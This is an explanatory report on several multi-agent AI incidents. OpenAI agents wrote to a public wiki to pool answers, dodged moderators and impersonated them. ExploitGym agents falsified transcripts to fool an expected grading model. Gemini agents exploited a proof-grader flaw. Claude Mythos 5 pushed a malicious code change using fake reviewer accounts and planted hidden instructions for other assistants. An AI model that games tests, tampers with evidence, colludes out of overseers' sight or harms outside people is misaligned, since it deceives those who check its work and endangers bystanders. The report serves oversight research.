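The agents' conduct affects oversight in different ways. An agent that copies another agent's answer may still be right, but its score no longer shows what it can do alone. An agent that defeats a test passes without having done the work. An agent that invents a reviewer, a source or a record to support a false claim leads someone weighing the evidence to trust that claim more than they should.

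### Pooled answers on a German wiki

In May 2026, AI agents started leaving notes on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone could edit. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts, most of them on this site, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents gave themselves 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

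The agents had to look up information on the web over several rounds. OpenAI intended them only to read web pages, but they found a way to write to some. They posted answers, asked for the ones they lacked and shared tips. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, infers from the messages that the tasks had a time limit, so an answer left by one agent saved time for the next.

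An agent that can find only 60 of 100 answers in time by itself might submit 90 correct ones with the wiki. The grader would be right to accept all 90, but a developer who reads the score would think that a single agent can find 90 by itself. The evidence channel here was the web, and the agents changed it during a test of how well they could search it, which misled those who relied on the scores. If the scores also served as a reward, training would have taught the model to look for other agents' notes. Willison suspects that the agents were in training and that this is how they knew which wiki to use, but he had no confirmation from OpenAI.

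Pooling answers is different from deceiving a judge who searches. One of the pages, judging by its name, was about wages in the American construction industry. A judge checking a figure on that subject could in principle have found the page and counted an agent's note as a source. The note would have led the judge to a wrong verdict only if its figure was wrong, and the agents had good reason to keep their notes accurate because other agents were going to submit the answers.

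The agents were less straightforward with the people who ran the site. A moderator cleaned up their posts on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents were making nearly 2,000 edits a day. When they noticed someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies under names at the end of the alphabet. Von Arx and colleagues also describe agents impersonating the moderators, which could have misled readers about who was writing.

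Von Arx and colleagues found the posts while looking for traces of AI agents on the public web, a search prompted by news of another incident. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of site agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included old wikis. OpenAI seems to have already known about the agents' activity on the wiki, which stopped on 22 June. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it stopped after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI.

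Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It described the incident as misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions, and said it was developing a framework for disclosing such cases. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when.

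### A message board for defeating a test

In July, another group of OpenAI agents tried to falsify the record of their work. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal software store.

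Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

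Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the data they were supposed to retrieve and could have submitted it. They held back because they believed another model would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained by the intended route. They were trying to fool that model, but OpenAI does not appear to have set up such a check.

Some agents tried to swap the program they had to break into for one with the right weakness, or to interfere with the scoring. Others developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all on a small scale. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task, because their transcripts would show that they had seen it.

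This was measurement tampering, in which the agents altered the transcript that others would use as evidence. A falsified transcript could have misled the model that the agents expected to grade them, as well as any person or monitor who read it later, including the investigators. The investigators could compare the agents' private reasoning with the recorded commands, but the 7% would not include any falsification that left no trace in either. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, had helped build the 2023 benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering.

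The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Nolan cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thinks OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was very forthcoming.

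The agents' conduct went unnoticed for some time. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July, six days after activity on the board had fallen sharply.

Both groups of OpenAI agents colluded through the environment. They also addressed some messages to particular agents by name, so part of what they did was ordinary messaging over a channel that OpenAI did not know about or had tried to close.

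### False proofs in a shared library

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical statements to prove. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and an automatic grader decided whether a proof counted. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a library where the system stored every accepted proof.

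Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents had properly solved 37 of the problems in just under an hour when one of them found a flaw in the grader that let an agent pass off an unproved statement as proved. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to "solve" the remaining 34.

The method spread much faster than such tricks do in training, because agents copied it from each other. They read the library to learn good technique and found false proofs there that were marked as accepted. At first the grader marked only solved problems as solved, but less than half an hour later, 34 of the 71 problems it had marked as solved (48%) were not.

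The agents fell into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% | Used the flaw despite an instruction not to cheat |
| Converted | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used the flaw |
| Protested | 24% | Refused to use it, and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Never noticed | 62% | Went on looking for real proofs until the problems ran out |

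According to the instruction, the organisers would detect any cheating and give no credit for it. Some of the agents that switched to cheating decided this was a bluff when they saw false proofs go unpunished. They were also under pressure, because a problem was closed to everyone else once one agent had solved it, and honest agents kept losing problems they had worked on.

The grader's verdicts would have misled the organisers about how much mathematics the agents had done, and the library misled other agents about what a valid proof looked like. The agents mainly defeated a test, but they also colluded through the environment, since a cheating agent only had to submit its proof for others to find the method in the library. DeepMind had built the library for sharing and told the agents to collaborate, so its agents, unlike OpenAI's, misused a channel they had permission to use. The Next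 Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the same behaviour appeared in separate runs.

### Invented reviewers for a malicious change

The clearest case of fabricated support comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, it gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The models were allowed to use the internet, and their developers' safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a public software project, run by people with no link to the test, offered a way in.

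The model submitted a malicious change to the project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Willison notes that it used one of these accounts to pose as someone who had reviewed the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, when someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The evidence channel was the project's public discussion. A maintainer who took the accounts at face value would have counted one opinion as several independent ones, the same error that judges made with reprinted news reports. The maintainer was also an overseer, perhaps without knowing it, because an AI system had made the change under review.

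The attempt failed. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting harm. Its staff then searched all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with its own model, Mythos 5.

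Mythos 5 also left hidden instructions where it expected other companies' or people's coding assistants to read them. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts, so this incident also involved collusion through the environment, though on a much smaller scale than at OpenAI.

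AISI warns that it saw few such events, under unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, but in others it acted the same way with correct instructions. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the episode as "a serious failure of alignment".

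A monitor can also read an agent's private reasoning, but in this case the reasoning was a poor guide. Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation after changing the model's notes on its earlier work. When 16 changes indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run. Even when the notes also told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, though, it usually acknowledged that attacking would harm a real person.

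Its reasons for thinking otherwise were often bad. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. They suspect that the model reasons towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, which could mislead a monitor even if the model never intended to deceive one.

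### How close this comes to planted evidence

As the investigators describe the four cases, no agent published false pages for an overseer to find in a search. The fake reviewers came closest, because they gave the maintainer false evidence about something he or she had to judge. But they approached the maintainer directly instead of planting the evidence for the maintainer to find.

This is only mildly reassuring. People noticed the German posts partly because there were thousands of them and many of the agents had put OpenAI in their names. A single plausible article on an obscure subject, written to support one wrong answer, would be far harder to notice, and a reader who did notice it might take it for an ordinary human mistake.

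The cases also suggest that agents interfere with whatever evidence they think will decide their score. The agents taking ExploitGym believed that a model would read their transcripts, so they worked on falsifying them. The agents on the wiki could write to the web, but they used that access to get right answers, not to persuade a grader that wrong ones were right. An agent that could publish pages and believed that a grader would search for them would have the means and motive to plant evidence. Nobody has documented that combination in these incidents.

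### Public traces and agents that objected

Coordinating in public made the wiki agents easier to catch. Von Arx and colleagues didn't need OpenAI's permission to study the posts, and they released the data so that others could check their work. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more sites. Fortune (2026) put the number at 12 and quoted Byrd, who said the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period his team first reported. By contrast, the ExploitGym agents' message board was inside OpenAI's systems, and outside investigators depended on the company for access.

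Public posts give an incomplete picture, however. They show what the agents wrote to each other but not their instructions or private reasoning, which METR could read in about 1,300 transcripts. The sites also kept records for different lengths of time, so some traces may have disappeared.

In DeepMind's experiment, some agents exposed the cheating. One went through the library, worked out what had happened and told three others that the proofs they could not follow contained no mathematics. Another confirmed that the flaw worked but declined to use it, then posted a public warning and filed a report before leaving the experiment. Some agents that had taken up the cheating also sent in technical descriptions of the flaw.

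These reports did not stop the cheating, because they went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. The agents also could not dispute a false proof or remove it from the library. DeepMind's researchers recommend giving agents shared channels that people and other agents can audit. The Next Web points out that cutting off communication would have stopped the agents from checking each other's work, though in this experiment it would also have slowed the spread of the method. An open channel seems worth having mainly if someone reads it and can act quickly, since the agents got through the remaining problems in under half an hour.

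Developers can't count on agents to object. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents on the message board had tried to report or stop what was happening. This may be because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. DeepMind's library, by contrast, was open to all 100 agents, including those that would object to what they found in it.
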